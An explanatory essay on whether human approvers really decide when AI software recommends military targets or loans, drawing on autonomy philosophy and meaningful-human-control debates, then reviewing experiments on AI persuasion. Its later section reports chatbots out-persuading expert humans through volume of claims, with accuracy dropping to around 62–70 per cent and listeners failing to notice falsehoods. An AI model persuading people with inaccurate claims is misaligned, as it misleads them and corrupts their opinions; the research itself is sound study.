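# Does the human in the loop still decide? AI influence on judgement, from everyday opinion to military targeting

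## What it means to have a human in the loop

A human in the loop is a person who must approve what an automated system proposes before the system can act. The system may also gather and sort the information behind the proposal. Banks can use this arrangement for loans, hospitals for diagnoses and armies for air strikes. People usually present it as a safeguard, on the grounds that a person can overrule the system when it is wrong. How well the safeguard works depends on what that person can still do when the proposal reaches them.

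*Inside the messy ethics of making war with machines* (MIT Technology Review, August 2023) describes an imagined commander in front of a bank of monitors. A chatbot reports that satellites have picked up a truck entering a city block marked as a possible staging area for rocket launches. It has already advised the artillery unit with the highest estimated chance of a kill to take aim and stand by. It lists none of the nearby buildings as civilian, but notes that nobody has yet confirmed this manually. A drone dispatched by the system shows the truck backing into a narrow passage between two compounds. The screen shows a button labeled "APPROVE FIRE ORDER", and the chance to hit the truck will soon be gone.

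The commander here is the approver, the person whose consent the strike formally requires. The truck is a nomination, meaning a person or place that someone or something has put forward as a target. If the commander presses the button, the record will show that a human being authorised the strike. It is harder to say whether the commander decided on it. To have decided, the commander would need to have had a real option to refuse, one that orders, habit or time pressure had not already ruled out. The commander would also need some basis for judging the truck besides the chatbot's account of it. Finally, the decision would have to depend on the facts, so that if the truck had been carrying bread, there would have been a fair chance of the commander noticing and holding fire. The story leaves it unclear whether any of these conditions is met. Almost everything on the monitors is a conclusion,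 and the only raw evidence, the drone video, shows the truck but not its contents.

### In, on and out of the loop

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban on "killer robots", sorted robotic weapons by how much humans are involved in their actions. A weapon with a human in the loop can select targets and fire only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires while an operator oversees it and can override it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires without any human input.

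The practical difference between being "in" the loop and "on" the loop is what happens when the person does nothing. If an approver in the loop hesitates or has left the room, the strike waits, whereas it goes ahead if a supervisor on the loop hesitates.

The United States Department of Defense uses nearly the same scheme. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the department's Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not by how sophisticated the technology is. Some guided missiles that steer themselves after launch count as having a human in the loop because a person identified the target beforehand.

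The two schemes differ in a piece of wording that matters a good deal for decision support. Human Rights Watch treats a human command as enough to put the human in the loop. Under the directive, a weapon in that category engages only targets "that have been selected by a human operator". The commander commanded the strike on the truck, but it is much less clear that the commander selected the truck, since the software picked it out of everything the satellites recorded and the commander agreed. If agreement counts as selection, there is a human in the loop however little that human contributes.

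Both supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons recognised early on that describing a human as in or on the loop did not guarantee effective supervision. Human Rights Watch treated a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to be effective. In support, it cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured lethal autonomous robots but wrote that oversight would fail if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

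### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) and many states define an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention after someone activates it. The person who activates it does not choose the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack, and may not know them (ICRC, 2021). Such a weapon need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines.

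A decision-support system gathers, ranks or recommends, and leaves the formal decision to a person. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, says that military versions may filter and flag information, forecast events such as enemy troop movements, or recommend an action, which can include nominating a target. Decision aids are not new, but software now does more of the working out. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told MIT Technology Review that the radar in the fighter he flew in the 1980s was a decision aid of sorts, since it alerted him to other aircraft and left him to work out what to do about them.

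If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something prevents it. If decision-support software makes the same mistake, the civilian is harmed only if a person believes the output and acts on it. In principle, that person provides a check that an autonomous weapon lacks. But Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and over-reliance can weaken this check until the operator passively approves whatever the software produces, which makes the software effectively an autonomous weapon.

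The same hardware can be either kind of system, depending on its setting. In the American Patriot missile system's manual mode, the operator engages the target that the system has detected and selected. In its "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the distinction has to depend on how a system is used, not on its design alone. That seems right, and it also applies to the human approver, who may be a serious check on a quiet morning but hardly one at all when forty nominations are waiting.

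Public debate has centred on weapons that fire by themselves. The United States has taken part in international talks about them since 2014, under a UN convention on conventional weapons, and the Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations that have called for a pre-emptive ban. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the AI company Anthropic's technology, and the Service titled its briefing for Congress on the affair *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In *Algorithms of war* (2023), Stewart and Hinds, both advisers at the Red Cross, remarked that AI that supports human decisions in armed conflict had drawn less attention. Two years later Blanchard and Bruun found the policy debate still focused mostly on autonomous weapons.

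On the public evidence, most of the AI now used in targeting appears to make recommendations to a person rather than act without one. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service described lethal autonomous weapons as "not yet in widespread development". MIT Technology Review wrote in 2023 that intelligent weapons that fully replace human decisions had probably not yet been used in practice, while tools that guide those decisions were spreading. One such tool, Ukraine's GIS Arta, pairs each known Russian target with the artillery unit best placed to shoot at it. Blanchard and Bruun cite reports of decision-support systems in Gaza and in the war between Russia and Ukraine. These sources do not count the systems in use, and armed forces do not disclose everything they field.

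The usual demand that every strike have a human in the loop is therefore weaker than it sounds. It would forbid an autonomous weapon from choosing its own targets, but it would not restrict decision-support software, because a human is present there by definition.

### The steps from a possible target to a strike

Armed forces divide the path to a strike into steps, which together make up the targeting cycle, or, more colloquially, the kill chain. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* names six for targets that turn up at short notice:

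1. Find: sensors detect a possible target, and staff nominate it for a closer look.
2. Fix: staff establish what it is and exactly where it is.
3. Track: sensors keep it under continuous observation.
4. Target: staff review the restrictions, choose a means of attack and obtain approval.
5. Engage: staff confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator.
6. Assess: staff compare the result with the effect they wanted.

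Targets that planners know about in advance, typically 72 to 96 hours before the mission, go through essentially the same steps, but more slowly. The whole sequence may have to fit into minutes at short notice, and the doctrine then advises commanders to consider running the steps at the same time.

Approval belongs to the fourth step. By then, a person or a system has already noticed the truck, identified it and located it. The staff who seek approval still have much to check, including the likely harm to civilians, the rules of engagement, the law of war and the no-strike list, which names places that forces must not attack. But these checks depend on the identification. For example, a no-strike list protects a clinic only if someone has matched the building on the screen to the clinic on the list. The doctrine also has staff confirm in the "engage" step that the target is hostile, but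 they may well repeat an earlier mistake if they rely on the same faulty information.

Autonomous weapons are used in this sequence only to carry out an attack. Decision-support software can be used at almost any stage, and Blanchard and Bruun observe that a system which prioritises targets influences which ones its user sees. An approver can therefore review a nominated target carefully without ever learning what the ranking left out.

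### Three meanings of "who decides"

"Who decided?" can mean three things, and the answer to each may be a different person. It can mean who had formal authority, so that the rules required their consent. It can also mean whose judgement made the difference to the outcome, or who is answerable and must explain the result and bear the consequences if it was wrong.

A loan application shows how formal authority, influence over the outcome and accountability can fall to different people. Suppose a bank requires an officer's signature on every application. An outside firm's scoring model gives one applicant 580 points, and the bank's credit committee has set the cut-off at 600. The officer reads the score, signs the refusal and opens the next file. She has the formal authority, but any colleague working the same way would also have refused the loan, whereas a cut-off of 570 would have let the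 applicant through. The outcome depended on the judgement of the committee and of the people who chose what the model would measure. If the applicant complains, the bank may well send a manager who has never seen the file to answer for the decision.

If the officer had telephoned the applicant's employer, learnt of a pay rise missing from the model's data and approved the loan against the score, she would have both held the authority and made the judgement herself. She would probably also have been answerable if the borrower had later defaulted.

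An officer's judgement can count even when she agrees with the machine. In an invented example, a machine scores a hundred applications and gets ten wrong. One officer signs all hundred as scored. Her colleague studies every file and corrects six of the ten errors. Their decisions on the other 94 files are identical. The officers differ in what they do when the score is wrong, and no single signed form can show that. The rate of agreement is not much better evidence, because an officer who reversed six scores at random would also agree with the machine on 94 files.

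In targeting, more than one person can hold formal authority. For planned missions in U.S. Air Force doctrine, the commander of the joint force gives approval, and the air component commander then passes the authority to engage to the operators who carry out the missions. Blanchard and Bruun say that both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems can also require people to settle general matters, such as types of target, during design and development. An engineer's choice of what counts as suspicious behaviour could therefore affect a given strike more than anything the approver thought that day. People remain answerable throughout. The ICRC told the United Nations that the humans using a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law. A machine's output can therefore change whether a strike goes ahead, but the machine cannot hold authority over the strike or answer for it.

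### Trust in machines, and two senses of autonomy

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, by following wrong advice or by missing what the machine fails to flag. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that research on aviation and monitoring tasks had found both forms of automation bias in people using automated systems without AI, so the bias predates current software.

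Both definitions depend on how accurate the machine is, so a person can be right to agree with it, and can disagree with it without having thought independently. The officer who reverses six scores at random, for example, would mostly be overturning correct ones, since nine in ten were right.

The word "autonomy" means different things for people and for weapons. A person's autonomy is the capacity to judge and act for reasons that are their own. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a capacity for self-rule whose two main elements are authenticity (having values and motives that do not come from manipulation or deception) and agency (having the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices). Both require competence, since a person has to understand a situation to endorse a reason or act on it effectively. An autonomous weapon has none of these capacities and is called autonomous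 only because, once active, it selects and attacks targets without further human action.

A soldier who activates an autonomous weapon after long and well-informed thought may exercise a good deal of autonomy. A commander deciding whether to strike a truck that software has recommended as a target may exercise much less, though no autonomous weapon is involved. Nobody has lied to the commander, who is free to refuse, but the commander may not understand enough about the truck or the software to tell a sound recommendation from a bad one.

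## When an influenced decision is still a person's own

Every decision is influenced by something. Instructors trained the commander who must approve the strike on the truck, staff briefed her that morning, and she has probably picked up opinions about rocket crews from people she no longer remembers. Her decision may still be her own even though software influenced it too. Philosophers have long disagreed about which influences make a decision no longer a person's own. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers still have not agreed on how to define autonomy in people's interactions with AI, which makes any loss of autonomy hard to measure.

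The main accounts are easier to compare on a single case, so suppose some details that the commander's original story left open. She approves the strike because the software recommends it. She has thought about her trust in the software and is glad of it, since she believes she would be slower and angrier without it. She came to trust the software on a training course where the instructors hid its failures and showed her only exercises in which it had been right. She also pays little attention to the drone video, and would most likely have approved the strike even if it had shown men unloading bread.

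### Endorsement, history and reasons

Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), made endorsement the test of whether a decision is a person's own. People have first-order desires, such as wanting a drug or wanting to get on with their work, and also desires about those desires. Frankfurt calls it a second-order volition when someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. He illustrates this with three drug addicts, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict hates his craving and fights it, so it moves him against his will. The wanton addict does not care which of his desires wins. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. His will is not free, because the craving would win whether or not he wanted it to, but he takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for doing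 so.

Trust in software is partly a belief, so a theory about desires has to be extended somewhat to cover the commander. If it is, she resembles the willing addict, because she follows the recommendation and wants to be the sort of officer who follows it. That makes the approval her own. Two other officers might give the same approval for the same truck. One might want to study every video but give in whenever the queue grows, like the unwilling addict. The other might never have considered whether he wanted to rely on the software.

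The training course does not affect this result, because Frankfurt places no essential restriction on how people form their second-order volitions. In a footnote he imagines that someone deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict. He suggests that both people may then be fully responsible for the drug-taking, though neither is solely responsible. He compares them to two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment, each fully responsible for the light coming on. If he is right, the instructors could be fully responsible for the strike without reducing the commander's responsibility.

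Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, also held that a person is autonomous only when she identifies with the influences that motivate her, but he added that the way she comes to identify with them must meet certain procedural constraints. He developed this account in his 1988 book, *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy*. The course seems to violate any sensible constraint of this sort, because the commander came to identify with her trust on evidence that someone else had filtered.

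John Christman judges whether an attitude is a person's own mainly by its history. Mele (2020), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions Christman proposed in 1991. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended. Her lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational. The commander did not resist her growing trust, but she did not know that the instructors had cut the exercises. Had she watched them do it, she would presumably have objected, so on Christman's account the trust is not fully her own.

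A second commander might have exactly the same beliefs and habits today but have taken an honest course that included the failures. Frankfurt's account cannot distinguish the two women, because their present attitudes are the same, but Christman's can, and in this case it seems to match what most people would say about them.

Such accounts may ask too much of people. Christman's *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* examines the worry that most citizens may fall short of the self-knowledge and reflective endorsement that political theories demand. His 1991 conditions partly address this worry, because a person need not have reviewed where her attitudes came from if she would have let them stand after doing so. But resistance to an influence doesn't always show that the resulting decision is not a person's own. A proud officer might strongly resist an accurate lecture on his own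 error rate and accept it only grudgingly, and it would be odd to conclude that his later, better decisions were not his.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of moral responsibility focuses on how a person reaches a decision rather than on her attitudes. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out the theory's two conditions. The mechanism that produces the decision must be the person's own, and it must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that a person using it would recognise strong reasons to act or not to act, and would act accordingly, across a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. An agoraphobic fails the responsiveness condition if he stays indoors when he could safely help someone outside who needs it. He knows that he ought to go out, but his phobia makes it extremely difficult for him to do so.

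The commander also fails it. Bread in plain view would be about as strong a reason to hold fire as she could have, and she would still fire. An honest training course would not change this, so her better-trained counterpart, whose trust Christman would accept, fails too.

In Fischer and Ravizza's sense, a person owns a mechanism when she has taken responsibility for it. She sees, based on her evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may judge her for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She must accept that others will hold her accountable, and she cannot blame the coin. By the same reasoning, a commander who knowingly adopts a policy of approving whatever the software recommends is answerable for that policy, even though her individual approvals no longer respond to the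 facts.

The accounts can also disagree in the opposite direction. An officer might want to be guided by the software, as her unit's policy requires, but be unable to stop herself from opening every video and looking for civilians. On Frankfurt's account, this counts against the decision being her own, because she wants to be rid of the desire that moves her. Yet she would certainly notice the bread. Whether the urge passes Christman's test depends on how it began. If it began when she saw an accident and rightly took it to heart, she might not have resisted it then, even though she resents it now.

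An approver is supposed to stop wrongful strikes. If she ignores the video, neither her satisfaction with her own habits nor an honest training course protects the people in the truck. Her responsiveness to reasons therefore matters most in judging whether her review works as a safeguard. How she came to trust the system matters more in deciding how much to blame her.

### Persuasion, nudging and manipulation

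Suppose a designer wants the commander to approve more strikes. The designer could show her a photograph, taken two days earlier, of the same truck beside a rocket launcher. This is persuasion, because it gives her a reason that she can weigh, and reject if the number plates do not match. The designer could also make the approval button large and put the option to refuse two menus down. This is a nudge, which makes one option more likely to be chosen by changing how the options appear, without removing the others or making them much harder to choose. Or the designer could add a countdown that reaches zero well before the chance to strike ends, knowing that hurried officers tend to approve. This is manipulation, because it exploits a weakness in her reasoning.

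Nudges are the hardest of these to judge. A screen that opens on a map of nearby homes and clinics also steers the commander, but towards evidence she needs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list "strong nudging" alongside brainwashing and subliminal persuasion as influences that give a person reason not to regard a decision as her own. They set no threshold for "strong". A reasonable test is whether the nudge makes the decision more or less sensitive to what is in the truck.

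Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how someone makes decisions. Concealment matters because a person who can see an influence can allow for it. Someone who gives in to an open threat knows why she did, while someone under a hidden influence thinks the choice was simply her own. The false countdown fits this account well because it hurries the commander only while she believes it.

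However, it seems possible to manipulate someone openly. A liaison officer might tell the commander, "If you let that truck go and it hits a school tonight, you can explain it to the parents." He has no new evidence about the truck and wants guilt to distract her from the question of what it is carrying. She knows exactly what he is doing, but it works anyway. Those who think manipulation must be hidden could reply that she does not see how strongly the remark affects her, or that this is pressure and not manipulation. The first reply makes "hidden" cover almost any influence that succeeds. The second is partly a dispute about words, but it does not solve the practical problem, because the remark has damaged her reasoning about the truck as much as a secret trick would have.

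If the objection is sound, telling users how a system influences them will not always protect them. Labelling the countdown as an estimate might well leave most officers feeling just as hurried.

Software can also steer people without anybody meaning it to. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the legal scholar Anna Rosalie Greipl writes that military decision-support systems can frame decisions and steer action, often without the user's awareness. She compares them to a smartwatch that suggests a rest and to Netflix's list of top picks. A ranking that puts trucks above vans may reflect only an engineer's guess. That isn't manipulation in most ordinary senses of the word, because nobody intended to steer the commander, but the commander may be no better able to correct for the guess than for a deliberate trick.

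### When it is reasonable to defer

An approver can be autonomous without judging every truck for herself. A patient who lets a surgeon decide where to cut is still autonomous, because she wants to live and is acting on a good reason to think that the surgeon understands tumours better than she does. Pilots flying in cloud learn to trust the artificial horizon over their own sense of balance, because relying on balance can lead them to fly into the ground. The greater reliability of an adviser or an instrument is a reason to follow it, and a person who follows it for that reason is acting for a reason of her own.

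No one can avoid deferring to others for long. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a pilot who inspects her aircraft still relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics whose work she cannot repeat. The argument for deference is stronger when the approver's mistakes would harm strangers. If software really did distinguish rocket crews from bakers better than a commander does, a commander who insisted on her own judgement would kill more civilians for the sake of her independence, which would be hard to justify.

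The argument is good, but it depends on the adviser being more reliable and on the person having grounds to think so. Those grounds have to concern the question she faces. Suppose that a thousand trucks enter the district in a month and 50 of them carry rockets. Software that correctly classifies 90 per cent of each group will flag 45 of the trucks carrying rockets and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. The commander sees 140 flagged trucks, of which only 45, about a third, carry rockets. A briefing that called the software "90 per cent accurate" would be true, but it would badly mislead her about how likely the flagged truck on her screen is to carry rockets.

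A good record can also hide why a system succeeds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a machine-learning system that learnt to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and classified new pictures without error. It relied on the background, since most of the wolf pictures had snow in them and the husky pictures did not. A user who knew only the score, and not about the snow, would have trusted the system with a husky in the snow, which it would have classified as a wolf. People often know when to doubt a human adviser. A patient may know that her family doctor is good with infections but not with rare cancers, and the doctor may tell her so himself.

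Someone who relies on a system can also ask for a second opinion, and she does not have to check it in every case or at the last moment. In a split-second emergency, for example, the normal policy is for a pilot to defer to the aircraft's collision-avoidance system, although she can override it if, say, the pilot of the other aircraft has obviously overridden his. Van den Hoven argues that the pilot must therefore check earlier. Before she enters a working environment, she should establish, or have others establish for her, that it will allow her to do what she ought to do. If she could have checked but did not, and the system then prevents her from avoiding a collision, her responsibility traces back to the missed check. Designers, in turn, must not make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

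A pilot who defers in this way is still acting on her own decision, which she made before take-off. The commander's decision to defer seems much less her own. Her instructors removed the failures from which she could have learned when to doubt the software, and she ignores the one independent source she has. A pilot is likely to find out if her altimeter is faulty, but a commander may never discover what was in a truck once it has burned. Without knowing that, she can learn almost nothing from a long run of approvals about how often the software was right.

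### Tracking and tracing

"Meaningful human control" is the demand that people have real and not merely formal control over the use of force. It became a slogan in debates about autonomous weapons before anyone had worked out in detail what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned Fischer and Ravizza's theory into two necessary conditions for it, which they call tracking and tracing. They wrote mainly about systems that act by themselves, but they count human operators and their decision-support interfaces as parts of the system, so the conditions can also apply to a commander and her software together.

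The tracking condition requires a decision-making system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software separate a person from the outcome. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a viewer leaves the Wimbledon final to make coffee. While he is away, rain stops play and the broadcaster switches to a recording of last year's final between the same two players, which Roger Federer won. The viewer returns, sees Federer serving for the title, switches off the television and concludes that he has won. Federer does win this year's final too, so the viewer's belief is true, and he had good grounds for it. But he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Nozick held that knowledge also requires that the person would not hold the belief if it were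 false, and would still hold it if it were true in slightly different circumstances.

In a strike, this means the soldiers' method would have to reveal any children at the target and report none if there were none. The system must respond to people's reasons as well as to the facts, so that it holds fire when a change on the ground gives them reason to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require perfection and accept that people will have to set a reliability threshold for each purpose.

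The commander and her software may be right about the truck in much the way that the viewer was right about Federer. Whether they track the relevant facts depends on what they would have concluded if the truck had carried bread. Even if the software could not tell bread from rockets, the pair might still track the difference if the commander looked at the video and could see the cargo. But she cannot correct an error that she shares. Greipl describes software that analyses how people walk to pick out threats. It may flag a civilian who has a disability and moves in ways missing from the training data, and if the officer also finds the movement suspicious, the mistake is likely to go unnoticed. The officer and the software then fail to track the difference between a fighter and a civilian, even though a human is in the loop.

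The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The usual illustration is a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of his earlier choice to drink.

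Decision support can easily split the two kinds of understanding between different people. For example, a commander might know that she is responsible for an order but overestimate the software, while its programmers know its limits but assume that a trained officer will catch its mistakes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe nearly the same situation for autonomous weapons. They conclude that nobody satisfies the condition, which leaves a responsibility gap even though everyone may have acted in good faith. They suggest training as part of the remedy, so that the person who expects to answer for the system also understands it.

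Some scholars, including Peter Asaro, have argued that a person must initiate each attack close to the time it happens. Roorda replied that commanders keep sufficient control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures when they deploy a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can be exercised well in advance, but they doubt that following a procedure guarantees real understanding of the machine. They cite former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. It includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether enemies could tamper with its software and whether staff could switch it off immediately.

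Both conditions can hold while the approver contributes nothing. A system may track the reasons of designers, legislators or policymakers instead of the operator's, and its outcomes may trace back to an engineer who understands it thoroughly and accepts responsibility. It would then meet both conditions even if the officer pressed the button in her sleep. The conditions can also hold for a deliberate crime. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law, for military advantage, the weapon is doing what she intends and she is plainly to blame. Tracking and tracing are therefore useful for deciding whether people control a system, but a narrower test is needed to establish whether a particular approver decided on a particular strike.

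### Reversing the recommendation and reversing the evidence

Two questions provide such a test. Would the approver have decided differently if the recommendation had been reversed and the evidence kept the same? And would the approver have decided differently if the evidence had been reversed and the recommendation kept the same? For the commander, the first question means imagining the same video of the truck with advice not to fire. The second means imagining a video that plainly shows bread while the software still recommends a strike.

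| If the recommendation is reversed | If the evidence is reversed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict stays the same | Verdict changes | She judged the evidence for herself |
| Verdict changes | Verdict stays the same | She followed the software whatever the evidence showed |
| Verdict changes | Verdict changes | Both counted, as when she fires only if the software and the video agree |
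| Verdict stays the same | Verdict stays the same | Something else settled it, such as an order or a mind already made up |

The commander as described belongs in the second row. A verdict that changes with the recommendation can be reasonable, because advice from a reliable source is a kind of evidence and a sensible officer should give it some weight. If no recommendation could change the officer's mind, the software would be no help even when it was right. A verdict that would stay the same even if clear evidence were completely reversed is much harder to excuse.

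In these questions, "the evidence" means what the approver could have seen. If a truck full of bread would have looked exactly like a truck full of rockets on every screen, she would have reached the same verdict about either one, however carefully she looked. The failure would then lie with whoever decided what information she should get.

The questions also concern her verdict, not the strike. Frankfurt (1969) argued in *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility* that a person may be responsible for a choice even when she could not have chosen otherwise, as long as the conditions that made the choice inevitable did not cause it. Suppose a superior will order the strike himself if the commander refuses. The truck will be hit whatever she concludes, but she may still have studied the video and made up her own mind. Whether the verdict is her own depends on what she would have concluded,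 by the same method, if the advice or the evidence had been different.

Nobody can directly test whether an officer would have decided a past strike differently given another recommendation or other evidence, because the officer cannot judge the same case afresh. Researchers can measure these effects in groups by giving similar people identical files, randomly assigning the recommendation each person sees and comparing the verdicts. They can then vary the evidence in the same way. The comparisons show how far the recommendation or the evidence shifts verdicts across the group, but not which individuals would have decided differently.

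## How conversation with AI changes opinions

Persuasion experiments use the same kind of random assignment. Researchers ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of them then talk with a persuader, while a control group does not, and everyone answers again. The persuasive effect is the average difference between the groups, so a ten-point effect could mean that everyone moved ten points or that one person in five moved fifty.

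In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human-written content in experiments. Later work found AI clearly more persuasive than humans, at least in typed conversation.

### AI against debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 paid volunteers. In the first three, each volunteer exchanged messages with either an AI system or a person about one of ten British policy proposals. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell volunteers whether their partner was an AI or a person. The researchers used commercial AI systems, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and instructed them to persuade by supplying information.

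The researchers tried hard to help the humans do well. All except a baseline group of random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the ten proposals they expected to argue best.

| Persuaders | Experience and preparation | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each; a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 points |
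| 87 selected laypeople | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better in major international competitions, including four world champions; eight hours of research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, spent studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | Instructions to use information | About 13 points |

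The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation. But their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance, and AI still led them by 4.1 points.

People can change a rating on a scale without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment used money. Volunteers received a £1 bonus and talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give any part of the bonus to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

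In September 2026 the researchers contacted the volunteers again. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions a second time, five to ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When people from the donation experiment received a new £1, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

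### Many claims, delivered quickly

AI's advantage seems to come largely from volume. In the first experiment, the debaters averaged 54 words a message and took about 95 seconds to write one, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The average number of fact-checkable claims (statements that someone could look up, whether or not they are true) in its conversations fell from about 37 to about 12.

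Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. This doesn't prove that the claims caused the effect, because the limits on the AI also made its messages shorter and slower. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell why more claims would persuade more people. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case, which would be a much worse reason to change their minds.

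Earlier experiments had already suggested that information helps make AI persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. The researchers varied the models and their instructions to see what affected persuasion.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with a gain of about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. Post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned from a large body of text, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were about the same size but had different post-training differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn they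 generated at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This raised one small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. An organisation would therefore not need the largest models to run a persuasive chatbot.

The models' persuasiveness also depended on their instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. Models were less persuasive than with the basic instruction when told to recast arguments in terms of the listener's moral values or to use "deep canvassing", in which a canvasser listens without judging and exchanges personal stories.

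Information about the individual made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models a participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it and, in some versions, details such as age and party. This increased persuasion by 0.4 points on average and never by more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

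A chatbot can also tailor its case during a conversation by answering the person's objections. The evidence that this makes it more persuasive is less settled. In the British experiments, GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a written message of 200 words, but Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction. Part of the British gap may be due to length, since several turns of conversation have room for many more claims than 200 words.

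### The cost in accuracy

Pushing the models to make more claims made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81 per cent of all the claims in their 2025 experiments as accurate, using another AI model whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment.

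The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Such conversations contained about 22 claims, 30 per cent of them inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with roughly one in an average conversation in the study.

In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, one of the researchers, explained the errors by saying that a system that must keep producing facts will eventually run out of good ones. The errors seem to be a by-product of the effort to persuade, not the reason it works. When the researchers instructed a model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive.

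The errors did not make the models less persuasive either. In the contest with the debaters, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of inaccurate claims also had almost no relation to whether volunteers felt that their partner had lied or made things up, so a dishonest campaign would not have to worry much about its audience noticing the falsehoods.

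### Voters and candidates

Opinions about well-known politicians can be harder to shift. About two months before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Nature*, December 2025). According to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), an account from Cornell University, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Science News reported different figures, with the larger shift towards Trump, but both shifts were still below four points.

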